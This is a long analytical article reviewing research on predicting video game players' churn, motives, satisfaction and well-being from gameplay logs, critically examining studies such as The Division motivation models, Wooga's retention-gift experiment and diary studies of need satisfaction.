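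Entrants in a 2017 contest also had to predict how long each player would keep playing. Yokozuna Data won with an error equivalent to being off by a factor of about two. In *The Winning Solution to the IEEE CIG 2017 Game Data Mining Competition*, Guitart, Chen and Periáñez (2019) credit a survival method that could handle censored players, meaning those who had not yet quit when the data ended.

The first test group came from two months after the training period, and the second from seven months after. Between them, in December 2016, *Blade & Soul* dropped its monthly subscription and became free-to-play. The winners' F1 score still rose from 0.61 on the first group to 0.63 on the second, and the next four teams also matched or improved on their earlier scores. Several lower-ranked teams did worse, including one that fell from 0.49 to 0.33.

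This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the teams had the test players' logs, without the labels, while they were building their models. The winners looked for features with the same distribution in the different datasets and used a different algorithm for each test group. They showed that a model can adapt to a new business model once there are data on how people behave under it, but a company still deciding whether to drop subscriptions has no such data.

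In a later, stricter test, Lee and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on logs from November 2017. The mean F1 was about 0.45 for other players from the same month, but the scores for players from January 2018 were between 0.04 and 0.3.

They also found that loyal customers, the only kind in the competition, are harder to predict than players in general. F1 ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 for loyal customers and from 0.6 to 0.72 for all players. Some of this difference may come from the churn rate, since a high F1 is easier to reach when more people leave. But Lee and colleagues point out that loyal players often quit for reasons outside the game, which can't be found in its logs. *CognitionNet* (2025) reports a similar problem at an online rummy company, where it was hard to get a model using aggregate features above 60% accuracy in predicting which of the most engaged players would keep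 playing as intensely. The model relied mainly on the time since the last game, entry fees and winnings, and hardly at all on how people played their cards.

### Sequence models and simulated players

Older models used summaries of player behavior, while newer ones use the sequence of events itself. *LUMOS* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict churn, activity and engagement together. It also takes known future events as input, such as scheduled matches and promotions, which forecasts based only on past data can't anticipate. Sequence models don't necessarily capture individual tastes, however. The patterns that *BehaviorFormer* finds in *Minecraft*, for example, are common to many players.

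Researchers have also used language models to simulate players. In *Beyond Playtesting*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of an online extraction shooter, a game in which players collect loot and must escape alive to keep it. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the game's vocabulary. They then trained it to predict whether each player would next fight, buy, sell or go offline, based on the player's profile, earlier actions and results. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

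On 10,000 real sequences of play, the trained model was 10.19 percentage points more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general-purpose model with no training on the game. Most of the gain, 8.34 points, came from training on players' actions, while adding profiles contributed only 1.85. The study doesn't compare the model with a simple rule such as repeating the last action. Such a rule could do well in a game where people often fight several battles in a row.

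Players had been trading items informally, which exposed them to fraud, so the game's developer introduced an official market. When Zhang and colleagues added the market to the simulation, informal trading among the simulated players fell from 27.4% to 1.5%. They conclude that the system can "faithfully reproduce real-world causal effects."

The evidence for that conclusion is thin because Zhang and colleagues don't report how far informal trading fell among real players. A language model could also easily guess the direction of the change, since it was trained on many descriptions of people preferring safe trades to risky ones. A designer would want to know whether 1% or 15% of players would keep trading informally, and a plausible simulation result doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier simulations, including the one in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer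 Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for relying on qualitative observations without checking numbers against real game data. They made such checks for next actions and battle results, but the market's effect needs one too.

### Gifts for players about to leave

To act on a forecast, a company needs to know what would change the outcome. Analysts often look for clues in what correlates with continued play. Harpstead, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *What Drives People*, used logs from 1.2 million players of the racing game *Forza Motorsport 5*. They grouped players by the race modes they used, then examined which in-game rewards and habits, such as winning medals, tuning cars or having many friends on Xbox, correlated with recent activity. They rightly call these measures design hypotheses. Active players may have more friends because friends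 keep them playing, or because people who play a lot make friends along the way. Helping players find friends would keep them in the game only in the first case.

Wooga tested an intervention directly. In *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games*, Runge, Gao and colleagues (2014) first predicted which high-value players would leave two of the company's games. According to a summary of the paper on Game Developer, high-value players were active players in the top 10% by revenue, and churn meant 14 days without logging in. The models reached AUCs between 0.76 and 0.93, good enough to identify many players at risk.

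The researchers then ran a month-long experiment in one of the games, the farming game *Monster World*. They randomly assigned players to three groups. In the first, high-value players received an offer of about $10 worth of free in-game currency after 14 days of inactivity. In the second, the offer also went to players whom the model predicted would leave within a week. The control group received nothing.

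| Group | Share of players | Final churn rate | Gift claimed by email | Gift claimed through Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift after leaving | 40% | 11.06% | 2% | 4% |
| Gift before predicted departure | 40% | 11.39% | 11% | 18% |
| No gift | 20% | 10.29% | – | – |

The group that received no gifts had the lowest churn, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The gifts also had no significant effect on revenue. The model did help Wooga reach players while they were still paying attention, since those who received the offer early were far more likely to claim it.

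Random assignment justifies comparing the groups' final churn rates, and those don't support the idea that the early gifts worked. The summary on Game Developer is more favorable because it compares how much churn rose during the experiment. Churn rose by 52% in the control group, which started from a lower rate, and by 36% in the group with early gifts. The post presents this difference as a 30% reduction in new churn.

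The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Based on the published test statistic, early gifts could plausibly have lowered the churn rate by up to 1.5 percentage points or raised it by up to 3.7. Few players claimed the gift, so the test also shows little about its effect on those who did. Runge and colleagues may be right to suggest that only a substantial change to the game, made well before players lose interest, would keep them, but the experiment didn't test this.

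The players most likely to leave aren't necessarily the ones a gift would persuade to stay. Suppose Mia has a 90% chance of leaving because she is starting a new job, and Noah has a 40% chance because he can't afford an item he needs. A gift would leave Mia's chance at 90% but lower Noah's to 10%. A churn model that predicted both risks perfectly would still rank Mia first. To find players like Noah, a company needs to compare similar players who did and didn't receive the gift.

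### Copying behavior without its reasons

Imitation learning trains an agent to act as people do. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the agent learns a policy π that makes the recorded human actions as probable as possible:

maximize Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the action a person took in situation s_t. The formula has no reward function. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, used this method to train a model that plays 3D games from the images on the screen. They recorded some players' inputs and added public gameplay videos, for which a second model guessed the inputs. They report competent play in simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS titles.

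A cloned policy contains some information about preferences. Under the Boltzmann formula, the log of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference between their Q-values. If a player takes the left path nine times out of ten and the right path otherwise, β times the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. But Q combines what the player wants with what the level offers. This player might like the shop on the left or want to avoid the archers on the right, and either reason could produce the same 2.2.

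If the designer removes the archers, a player who likes the shop will still go left, but one who only wanted to avoid the archers no longer has a reason to. A clone trained only on the version with archers has no basis for choosing between these predictions. Training it on levels with and without archers would help, because it could learn how people respond to them. Its predictions about changes that the training data don't cover would still be guesses, and designers face the same problem when they test new levels on clones of their players.

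Prediction alone can be enough when the setting stays the same. A company that wants to know how many servers it will need on Saturday doesn't need to know why people play on Saturdays, and a clone can be a good teammate in the game it was trained on. But fewer uses meet this condition than it seems. Lee and colleagues found that prediction scores can collapse within two months. Acting on a forecast may also change the setting, as a matchmaking system does with every match when it chooses opponents to keep people playing.

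The same limit applies to an AI assistant that learns to schedule meetings by copying someone's calendar. The calendar may show that this person never accepts meetings on Friday afternoons, which is enough to schedule next week correctly. If the person keeps that time free to pick up a child from school, they will no longer need the rule once the child can walk home alone, but the assistant will still keep Friday afternoons free.

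## Predicting what players say they want from how they play

A cloned policy can reproduce what players do without capturing why they do it, but players can give some of their reasons when asked. Several research groups have tried to predict these answers from gameplay logs. If the predictions were accurate, a company could survey a few hundred players and estimate the motives of millions.

The most confident claim comes from research on the online shooter *Tom Clancy's The Division*. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best models were 92% to 94% accurate on players left out of the training data, which it calls "near certainty." In *What Makes Us Tick*, a talk for game developers, Canossa (2020) advertised 93% to 97% accuracy for the same method.

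### From survey answers to ranked pairs

Melhart and colleagues started with 443 players, who filled in a web questionnaire in 2018. The logs covered play between 2016 and 2018. The researchers removed outliers and incomplete or corrupted records, partly because the logging service had inflated some playtimes. This left 298 players, so the results apply to the two thirds whose data looked normal.

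For each player, the researchers computed 26 game metrics, such as days played, time spent in groups, missions completed, equipment strength, and time in the Dark Zone, an area where players can kill and rob each other. Four more features recorded which play style an earlier cluster analysis had assigned to the player. Adventurers mostly do missions alone, elites have the best equipment, all-rounders cooperate against computer-controlled enemies, and social Dark Zone players prefer to compete.

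The questionnaire has 24 statements, which players rate on a five-point scale. Twenty-one cover autonomy, competence and relatedness, and three cover presence, the feeling of being inside the game's world. Melhart and colleagues call the four average scores motivation, but the scores are closer to measures of need satisfaction. A high competence score means a player felt capable, while someone who badly wants to master the game may score low because they keep dying.

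The next step turned the scores into comparisons. Suppose Carla played for 200 hours, 60 of them in groups, and Dev played for 120 hours, 90 of them in groups. Carla's competence score is 4.2 and Dev's is 3.5. The learner receives the difference between their features, (80, −30), with the label +1 because Carla scored higher. It also receives the reverse difference, (−80, 30), with the label −1.

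A ranking support vector machine then looks for a rule that gives these differences the right labels. In the linear version, the rule is a weight for each feature:

w · (x_i − x_j) > 0 means that player i ranks above player j

Here x_i and x_j are the two players' features, and w is the vector of weights. The method chooses weights that separate the two labels by a wide margin, even if that means some errors. The nonlinear version classifies a new difference by its similarity to differences in the training data, so it can learn, for instance, that group play matters only for people who play a lot.

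The researchers split the players into ten groups, or folds. They trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fold. They formed the pairs after splitting the players, so no test player had appeared in training.

### What the accuracy means

Accuracy is the share of player pairs for which the model correctly predicts which player gave the higher answers. The averages cover all ten folds and all four scores, and the last column gives the accuracy on the best single fold for each score.

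| Features | Model | Average accuracy | Best folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four play styles | Linear or nonlinear | 57% | 65–73% |
| 26 game metrics | Linear | 74% | 83–89% |
| 26 game metrics | Nonlinear | 79% | 91–94% |
| All 30 features | Linear | 75% | 83–89% |
| All 30 features | Nonlinear | 80% | 92–94.5% |

The headline figures of 92% to 94% come from the best folds, and 80% is the figure to expect for new players. Choosing the best fold can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. Predictions from play style alone average 57% but reach 73% on one fold for competence. These predictions are poor partly because each player has only one style, so the model has no information to distinguish an adventurer who feels more competent from one who feels less so.

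Results vary so much between folds because each fold has only about 30 players. Thirty players form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Melhart and colleagues report between 471 and 681 test examples per fold, depending on the score, because they counted each pair in both directions. The reversed pairs add no information, since comparing Carla with Dev gives the same result as comparing Dev with Carla.

The pairs aren't independent either. Each player can appear in 29 of them, so one person who ticked boxes at random can spoil 29 comparisons. For a model that ranks n players at random, the standard deviation of pairwise accuracy is:

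√((2n + 5) / (18n(n − 1)))

With 30 players, this is 6.4 percentage points. If the 435 pairs were independent, it would be 2.4 points. A fold therefore contains about as much information as 60 independent pairs, and a model that only guessed would typically score about 60% on the best of ten folds.

The average of 80% is also slightly inflated, because Melhart and colleagues removed close pairs from the test, which made it easier. They kept a pair only if the two scores differed by more than 10%. Judging by their counts, they kept 55% of the possible pairs for autonomy and 79% for relatedness, and about two thirds overall. Removing close pairs makes sense in training, because a small gap between two questionnaire averages may just be noise.

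The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming, as in the conversion table, that predictions and scores are jointly normal with correlation r. The chance of ordering a pair correctly is then:

Φ(r·d / √(1 − r²))

Here d is the gap between the two players' scores, measured in standard deviations of such gaps, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of getting a pair right is close to 50% when the gap is tiny and rises as the gap grows. A model that gets 80% right among the two thirds of pairs with the largest gaps would get only about 57% right among the rest, or 72% overall. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, whereas 80% on all pairs would correspond to 0.81.

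The researchers also tried 25 settings for the nonlinear model and don't mention using a separate group of players to choose among them, which may have raised the average slightly. Even so, a correlation near 0.65 would be remarkable for a questionnaire about feelings.

### Whether ranking removes reporting bias

Melhart and colleagues have good reasons to treat answers as rankings. People judge an experience against what they are used to and what they have just experienced, so they may find it easier to say which of two levels was more fun than to rate either one. The numbers on a five-point scale are also arbitrary. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" may take a much larger change in feeling than from "neutral" to "agree," but an average counts both as one point. Rankings also tend to be more consistent than ratings, and Melhart and colleagues cite studies in which even converting ratings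 into rankings afterwards improved reliability.

They go further and say that their approach eliminates reporting bias. A small example shows why it doesn't:

| | Actual feeling of competence | Answering habit | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 3.0 | Adds a point to everything | 4.0 |
| Dev | 3.5 | Adds nothing | 3.5 |

Dev feels more competent, but the comparison ranks Carla higher. Ranking removes only distortions that everyone shares, such as a general reluctance to tick "strongly agree." It would remove Carla's habit if she were comparing two levels of the game, because both of her ratings would include the extra point. Melhart and colleagues compared different people, so their rankings keep every difference in how generously people answer.

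In discussing limitations, they concede that averaging the answers introduces reporting bias. They suggest measuring how far each person's answers depart from their own baseline, which would deal with Carla's habit. The rule for dropping close pairs has a related problem. A 10% difference is meaningful only if the scores are real quantities, but the case for ranking assumes they aren't.

Reporting bias could even make the model look better. People who love the game probably play more, and they may also give higher ratings on every question. A model could then predict the answers from general enthusiasm without learning anything about competence or autonomy. To see what the models had learned, Melhart and colleagues compared the ten players with the highest predicted scores with the ten with the lowest. Across all four scores, the two groups differed most in overall playtime, especially in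 completed missions, fights with other players and time in groups. For relatedness, the top group stood out somewhat for social play, both friendly and hostile, while presence showed no visible pattern.

Melhart and colleagues take this as support for self-determination theory, but enthusiasm would produce much the same results. They could have tested whether the competence model predicts competence better than it predicts relatedness, but they don't report doing so.

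Timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Players answered the questionnaire once, while the logs combined as much as two years of play. Finishing many missions may have made players feel competent, rather than the other way around. Ballou and colleagues found only weak links between need satisfaction and play in the short term, so the association in *The Division* doesn't show that satisfaction keeps people playing.

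Some newer data let researchers compare ratings given by the same person. Luo and colleagues describe the AGAIN dataset, in which 124 people continuously rated their own excitement while watching recordings of their play in nine games. The dataset has more than 1,100 videos and 37 hours of play. Researchers can use it to check whether a player found one moment more exciting than the moment before, and a habit of giving high ratings doesn't affect the answer.

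### Weaker links in other games

Most other studies that compare logs with motives or personality have found much weaker relationships. *Why MMORPG players do what they do* (Suznjevic and Matijasevic, 2010) tested nine expected links between a motive and the time players spent on an activity. Students recruited 104 *World of Warcraft* players for course credit. The players took Yee's motivation questionnaire and installed software that recorded their activities to the second, logging 11,775 sessions over about seven weeks.

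| Motive and activity | Correlation, all players | Players with extreme scores who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement and raids | 0.11 | 61% |
| Advancement and fighting players | −0.03 | 37% |
| Mechanics and fighting players | −0.10 | 38% |
| Competition and fighting players | 0.21 | 42% |
| Socializing and chatting | 0.13 | 56% |
| Relationships and chatting | 0.17 | 68% |
| Teamwork and dungeons | −0.16 | 17% |
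| Teamwork and raids | 0.17 | 77% |
| Discovery and quests | 0.12 | 62% |

With 104 players, a correlation must reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation between competition and fighting other players reaches that threshold, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the nine correlations tested.

The last column includes only players above the 80th percentile or below the 20th on the motive. A player fits if they spent more time than average on the activity after a high score, or less after a low one. For teamwork and raids, 77% of these players fit, but across the whole sample, the player with the higher teamwork score raided more in only about 55% of pairs of players. As in *The Division*, leaving out the unclear cases makes the result look better.

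The study also suggests why single activities are poor guides to motives. Of the players who scored high on advancement, 89% spent more time than average on either raids or fighting other players, and few did both. Both activities are ways to advance, so neither correlates much with wanting to. The 89% is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how many low scorers also did one or the other. An activity can also stop indicating a motive as players progress. Players who have reached the maximum level and own strong equipment can complete dungeons easily, so those who enjoy teamwork look for it in raids.

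Personality seems even harder to infer from logs. For *You are who you play you are*, Tekofsky (2017) collected a 100-item personality questionnaire from more than 13,000 players of the online shooter *Battlefield 3*. After a change to the game statistics database made many entries unusable and others were filtered out, 5,426 players remained. Tekofsky compared 170 measures of play with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). Of the 850 correlations, 58 were significant after a correction for the number of tests, but none was above 0.2 and they formed no sensible pattern. The sample was large enough to detect correlations as small as about 0.06, so it would have clearly revealed a strong relationship between any of these measures and a trait.

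The logs did contain information about the players, since age was strongly related to play. Older players acted more slowly and performed worse. Tekofsky suggests that experienced players, who probably dominated the sample, settle on similar effective tactics, so personality affects their play less.

Tekofsky contrasts these findings with laboratory studies that reported correlations of up to 0.5 in role-playing games. The two best-known studies had 24 and 44 players. With 24 players, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and the smaller study reported significant correlations for extraversion between 0.40 and 0.50. A true correlation of 0.2 could have reached significance in that study only if chance had doubled it. Tekofsky offers other explanations, including that the laboratory studies recorded detailed choices, such as what players said in conversations,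 while *Battlefield 3* provided only totals. This may be part of the answer, but showing it would require a large study with detailed records. Tekofsky also cites research on 1,040 *World of Warcraft* players that found correlations below 0.2. Those researchers concluded that personality does show in play, so much of the disagreement is about how large a correlation has to be to matter.

Other work has looked for specific motives. *Give Me a Reason to Dig* (Canossa, Martinez and Togelius, 2013) used *Minecraft* logs to predict scores on the Reiss Motivational Profile, a questionnaire about basic drives such as curiosity and vengeance. *Curiously motivated* (Schaekermann, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) compared the behavior of 1,745 players of the online shooter *Destiny* with their questionnaire scores for four kinds of curiosity: social, sensory or cognitive, novelty-seeking and explorative.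 It makes sense to separate them because a player who joins every group and one who searches every cave may both be curious but will leave very different logs.

The games people choose may also reveal something about their motives. According to NYU's *The psychology behind why children are hooked on Minecraft*, Togelius found that *Minecraft* players are substantially more curious than the general population and less driven by vengeance. In a survey of about 3,000 players, Tekofsky found that motives explained about 10% of the variation in genre preferences, or a correlation of about 0.32.

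These results are not directly comparable with those for *The Division*. A correlation between one motive and one activity is weak evidence of how well a model could predict that motive from 26 features together. Ten measures unrelated to one another, each correlated at 0.2 with a motive, could together reach a correlation of √(10 × 0.2²), or about 0.63. Real game metrics overlap heavily, because someone who plays more hours also completes more missions, so the gain from combining them would be smaller. The strong result for *The Division* could be genuine, but it needs a test on a new group of players, with the close pairs included.

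Luo and colleagues, however, cite 2022 research by Green and others in which behavioral data did not predict which play style people said they had. The same kind of data did predict how closely players resembled procedural personas, which are artificial players with goals set by a designer. A label inferred from logs may therefore be one that the player would reject.

### Games built to measure people

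Employers also use games that psychologists designed to measure job applicants' personalities. Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025), in *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, combined 18 studies that compared scores from such games with scores from ordinary questionnaires. They report an average correlation of 0.516, but their tables show that this is Fisher's Z, a transformed correlation. Converting it back gives a correlation of about 0.47, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 66%.

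This average includes ten studies of what Fadillah and colleagues call gamified assessments, which add stories, points or pictures to a conventional test. A questionnaire presented as a story would be expected to agree with an ordinary questionnaire. In the eight studies that measured people by how they played, the average correlation was about 0.40, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

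Correlations in the individual studies also vary widely, from 0.10 to 0.80. Two of the eight game studies relied mainly on finding patterns in play data, which makes them the closest to the research on commercial games. One found a correlation of 0.78 among 80 people, and the other found 0.10 among 142. The designers of a purpose-built game can give everyone the same relevant choices, but evidently this doesn't guarantee a good measure of personality.

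All of these studies measure success against self-reports. This test is circular, and Lu and colleagues avoided it by using bots with known traits. A perfect model of Carla's answers would reproduce her habit of adding a point. It would help predict her answers to the next survey, but it wouldn't help us decide whether she or Dev needs an easier level.

### Many comparisons from few people

Developers of AI systems use similar comparisons to train reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between them. Usually the same person judges both answers, so a tendency to rate everything highly cancels out, unlike in *The Division*, but personal tastes still affect the choices. If 50 annotators each make 1,000 comparisons, a fondness for long answers among a few of them can affect thousands of pairs. A model that learned this fondness would score better on new pairs from the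 same annotators. Testing it on comparisons by annotators who took no part in training would show whether it has learned preferences that other people share, provided the test also includes the pairs people found hard to decide.

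## Whether satisfaction predicts what players do next

Melhart and colleagues concluded from *The Division* that logs can reveal how satisfied players feel. If so, satisfaction should be related to what players do. Self-determination theory predicts that people who felt free, capable and close to others in a game should expect to feel that way next time, and so should want to play again. Many surveys support this, finding that players who report more satisfaction also report more enjoyment and firmer intentions to continue. But those intentions are also self-reported. In *All BANG, little buck* (January 2026), Ballou and colleagues checked the prediction against logs.

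### A month of diaries

The main study followed 555 American adults from the Open Play project for 30 days and tested hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Every day at 2 p.m., participants rated three statements about their most recent gaming session on a seven-point scale, one for each need. They also rated how well daily life had met the same needs over the past day. The researchers then checked the Xbox, Steam and Nintendo logs for any play in the next 24 hours, and found it after 51.6% of the surveys.

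The analysis separates a player's better and worse days from lasting differences between players. Leaving out the terms for frustration in daily life, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a_i + β_w(x_it − x̄_i) + β_b·x̄_i

P is the chance that player i plays in the 24 hours after survey t. x_it is the player's satisfaction score on that survey, and x̄_i is their average score over the month. The term a_i allows some players to play more often than others for any reason. β_w measures how P differs after a session that was better than usual for that player, and β_b measures how P differs between more satisfied and less satisfied players.

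The estimate of β_w was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.12. One extra point of satisfaction therefore multiplies the odds of playing by exp(0.04), or about 1.04. That would raise the chance of playing from 51.6% to roughly 52.6%. Even at the top of the interval, the chance would be less than 55%.

| One point above the player's own average | What changed | Estimate | 95% interval |
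|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in games | Need satisfaction in daily life | 0.24 points higher | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Satisfaction in games | Odds of playing in the next 24 hours | 4% higher | 3% lower to 12% higher |
| Frustration in games | Odds of playing in the next 24 hours | 7% lower | 13% lower to almost no change |
| Frustration in daily life | Odds of playing in the next 24 hours | 8% lower | 15% lower to no change |

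Satisfaction in games clearly rose and fell with satisfaction in daily life. But participants gave both scores in the same survey, so a good mood could have raised both.

Ballou and colleagues also expected people to play more after a frustrating day, to make up for what the day had lacked, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Frustration within a game seemed to discourage play slightly, but this result came from one of many secondary tests and was only just statistically significant.

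The comparison between players is much less informative. Its coefficient, β_b, was also 0.04, but the interval ran from −0.29 to 0.37, or from 25% lower odds of playing to 45% higher. The diaries are good evidence that an unusually satisfying session makes little difference to whether someone plays the next day, but they leave open whether people who are generally more satisfied play more often.

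### Ratings in the middle of a session

Diary answers depend on players remembering a session that may have ended the night before. Ballou and colleagues therefore used a research version of *PowerWash Simulator* that asked players about every ten minutes to rate how competent they felt and how much they were doing what they really wanted to do. The dataset covers 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players. Regressions predicting session length used 22,742 sessions, and those predicting the time until the next session used 20,724, presumably because the others lacked a rating or an earlier session for comparison.

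On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 10, a player who usually reported 1 and now reported 10 would play for an estimated 5.9 minutes longer, with an interval from 1.4 minutes less to 14.2 minutes more. Their next session would start an estimated 3.7 hours sooner, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.6 hours, which excludes zero.

However, a player's ratings rarely jumped from 1 to 10, and typically varied by only 0.7 points from session to session. According to the study's coefficients, a 0.7-point rise is associated with about 25 more seconds of play and a return about 20 minutes sooner. Players with higher average ratings also had longer sessions, but only by about 1% per point. This comparison between players is far more precise than the one in the diaries, but it covers only one game.

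### Similar hours, different experiences

The pattern is similar over longer periods. Ballou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between need satisfaction and two weeks of logged play in the *Animal Crossing* and *Plants vs. Zombies* data that Johannes and colleagues collected. Hours played are therefore hardly better than chance for picking the more satisfied of two players.

Brühlmann, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Motivational Profiling of League of Legends Players*, compared 750 players' reasons for playing with about 18 months of match records. They recruited the players from the Reddit forum for *League of Legends*, a competitive team game, and sorted them into four profiles. "Amotivated" players were more likely than average to doubt that they had a good reason to play. "External" players felt more guilt or pressure from others. "Intrinsic" players played almost purely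 for fun, and "autonomous" players combined fun with a sense that the game mattered to them.

| Profile | Players | Enjoyment (1–7) | Negative feelings (10–50) | Matches | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivated | 220 | 5.0 | 21.5 | 1,510 | 614 |
| External | 329 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 1,596 | 632 |
| Intrinsic | 90 | 6.1 | 16.4 | 1,560 | 633 |
| Autonomous | 111 | 5.7 | 19.7 | 1,670 | 616 |

The hours include both ranked matches, which count toward a player's public standing, and unranked ones. External and intrinsic players differed by more than a point in enjoyment and almost nine points in negative feelings, but their average playtime was almost the same. Players who were more driven by guilt spent slightly more time in ranked matches, with a correlation of 0.11. Playing for fun had no significant correlation as large as 0.1 with hours played.

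The profile names exaggerate the contrast, since even the amotivated group scored 5.1 out of 7 on playing for fun. People who follow a game's forum are also likely to be enthusiasts. A wider sample might include people who dislike the game and rarely play it, which would strengthen the link between enjoyment and hours played.

### Hours and well-being

Some studies ask how players are doing in general, because satisfaction with a game is not the same as welfare. Johannes and colleagues asked players how often they had experienced good and bad feelings over the past two weeks. Each extra ten hours of logged play was associated with slightly better feelings, by 0.06 standard deviations in *Animal Crossing* and 0.10 in *Plants vs. Zombies*. If people only notice improvements of at least half a standard deviation, an *Animal Crossing* player would need about 80 extra hours in two weeks to notice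 one.

Hours alone explained about 1% of the variation in these feelings. A model that added need satisfaction, enjoyment and feeling pressured to play explained 15% in *Animal Crossing* and 29% in *Plants vs. Zombies*. The added measures, like the feelings, were self-reported in the same survey. Few of the invited players responded (0.21% for *Plants vs. Zombies*), and the surveys took place during a pandemic that had closed off many other leisure activities.

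Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, recruited players independently of the game companies. They linked surveys of 703 American adults to Nintendo Switch logs and measured playtime over twelve periods, from the last hour to the last year. Playtime did not significantly predict life satisfaction, current mood, depressive symptoms or general mental well-being for any period.

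A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. To argue that hours don't matter, the researchers needed to rule out any effect large enough for people to notice. They took 0.3 points on a five-point scale as noticeable and assumed that people have about five hours of leisure a day, which gives a threshold of 0.3/5 = 0.06 points per daily hour of play. The whole 99% confidence interval had to lie between −0.06 and 0.06. For general well-being over two weeks, it ran from −0.02 to 0.18, and no time window passed the test for any outcome. The study therefore found no evidence of a link but did not show that there is none.

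The sample made the question hard to answer clearly. More than half of the players had no logged session in the two weeks before the survey. The logs covered only games published by Nintendo or its close partners, so some of these apparently casual players may have played other games a great deal.

Players' own view of how gaming affected their lives did predict well-being. They rated how much gaming interfered with or supported their work or studies, social life, thinking, emotions and daily routine. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with about 0.24 points more well-being.

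This measure of value needs caution because the researchers wrote it for the study and nobody had validated it. They point out that people who feel low may blame their games whether or not the games are responsible, so perceived value may partly measure how people feel about their lives in general. One of their checks is consistent with this. After they adjusted for how well daily life met people's needs, the typical estimate fell to 0.11 and its p-value rose to 0.014, above the study's threshold of 0.01.

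### The contrary evidence from Ubisoft

In *UPEQ*, Azadvar and Canossa (2018) developed the Ubisoft questionnaire that later supplied the satisfaction scores for *The Division*. They compared players' answers with behavior recorded by the game and found that autonomy, competence and relatedness each independently predicted playtime, spending and playing in a group.

This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because a statistically significant predictor can be very weak. With 1,000 players, a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5% level, so one researcher could report that satisfaction predicts playtime and another could report, from the same data, that the link is negligible.

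The wording of the questionnaire also matters, because some of the link with behavior may come from asking about the behavior itself. *Measuring Players' Experience of Need Satisfaction in Digital Games* (Kayser, Perrig and Brühlmann, 2021) lists the statements. Three of the six on competence concern improvement, such as "My mastery of the game improved with practice." Someone with 500 hours in a game can agree with that even if they no longer enjoy it. One statement on relatedness describes the people a player regularly meets in the game as friends, which is more likely to be true of someone who plays in a group.

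Kayser and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 369 *League of Legends* players and found that the answers did not form the three intended scales. For instance, the relatedness scale includes statements about other players and about fictional characters, but the two groups of statements behaved like separate measures. The autonomy and relatedness scores still predicted enjoyment, so the questionnaire captures something about players' experience, but it is less clear that each score measures the need it is named after.

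### Why logs can still predict satisfaction

Even allowing for those problems, Melhart and colleagues ranked players' scores far better than a correlation of 0.07 would suggest. Their model used 26 measures of play, and a player's mix of activities can show things that total hours don't. In *League of Legends*, the intrinsic and autonomous players helped teammates in unranked matches more often than amotivated players did, although the groups played for similar hours. The mix of activities can't be the whole explanation, because total playtime also mattered in *The Division*.

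The two kinds of study also cover different lengths of time. Whether someone plays tomorrow depends on many passing circumstances, which partly cancel out in a long record. Suppose a lasting trait has a correlation r with one day's play. If everything else that affects play varied independently from day to day, the correlation with a total over n days would be:

r_n = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

If the other influences on play cancelled out over time, a correlation of 0.07 with a single day's play would grow to 0.36 over 30 days and to about 0.86 over 18 months. In *League of Legends*, the correlations stayed near 0.1 even over 18 months. Many of those influences evidently last, as jobs, children and school timetables do, so longer records help, but much less than this calculation suggests.

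Surveys also miss most of the people who have already quit. Suppose 100 people start a game and half of them enjoy it. A year later, 40 of the 50 who enjoy it are still playing, along with 5 of the 50 who don't. Of the 45 who remain, 89% enjoy the game, compared with 50% of a new group starting today. A survey of all current players would show that long-time players are more likely to enjoy the game, and a model could use how long people have played to predict their survey answers.

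In the same example, enjoyment is only weakly linked to whether someone quits the next day. If people quit at a steady rate over the year, about 0.06% of those who enjoy the game leave each day, compared with about 0.6% of those who don't. Enjoyment makes a large difference to who is still playing after a year, but it changes the chance of quitting the next day by about half a percentage point. The diary study was much too small to detect a difference of that size.

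### Habit, free time and short questionnaires

Ballou and colleagues suggest habit as one explanation for the weak link between satisfaction and later play. A person who always starts a game after dinner may do so whether or not last night's session was any good. They also suggest that a satisfying session might leave people with less appetite for another. The *PowerWash Simulator* results are some evidence against this second idea, since players came back slightly sooner after better sessions. Habit fits the data, but neither study tested it directly, and a fixed work schedule would produce equally regular play. Even if habit does explain the weak link, hours played would still not be a reliable measure of satisfaction.

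Limited free time is harder to dismiss, since someone who loves a game may still have to work. Busy days unrelated to satisfaction would mostly just make the estimates less precise. But if people have their best sessions on Sunday evenings and rate them at 2 p.m. on Monday, the next 24 hours include a weeknight with little time for games. This would hide a real wish to play more, and the analysis doesn't adjust for these day-to-day changes. Even so, playing time that mainly depends on work schedules is a poor guide to how much someone values a game.

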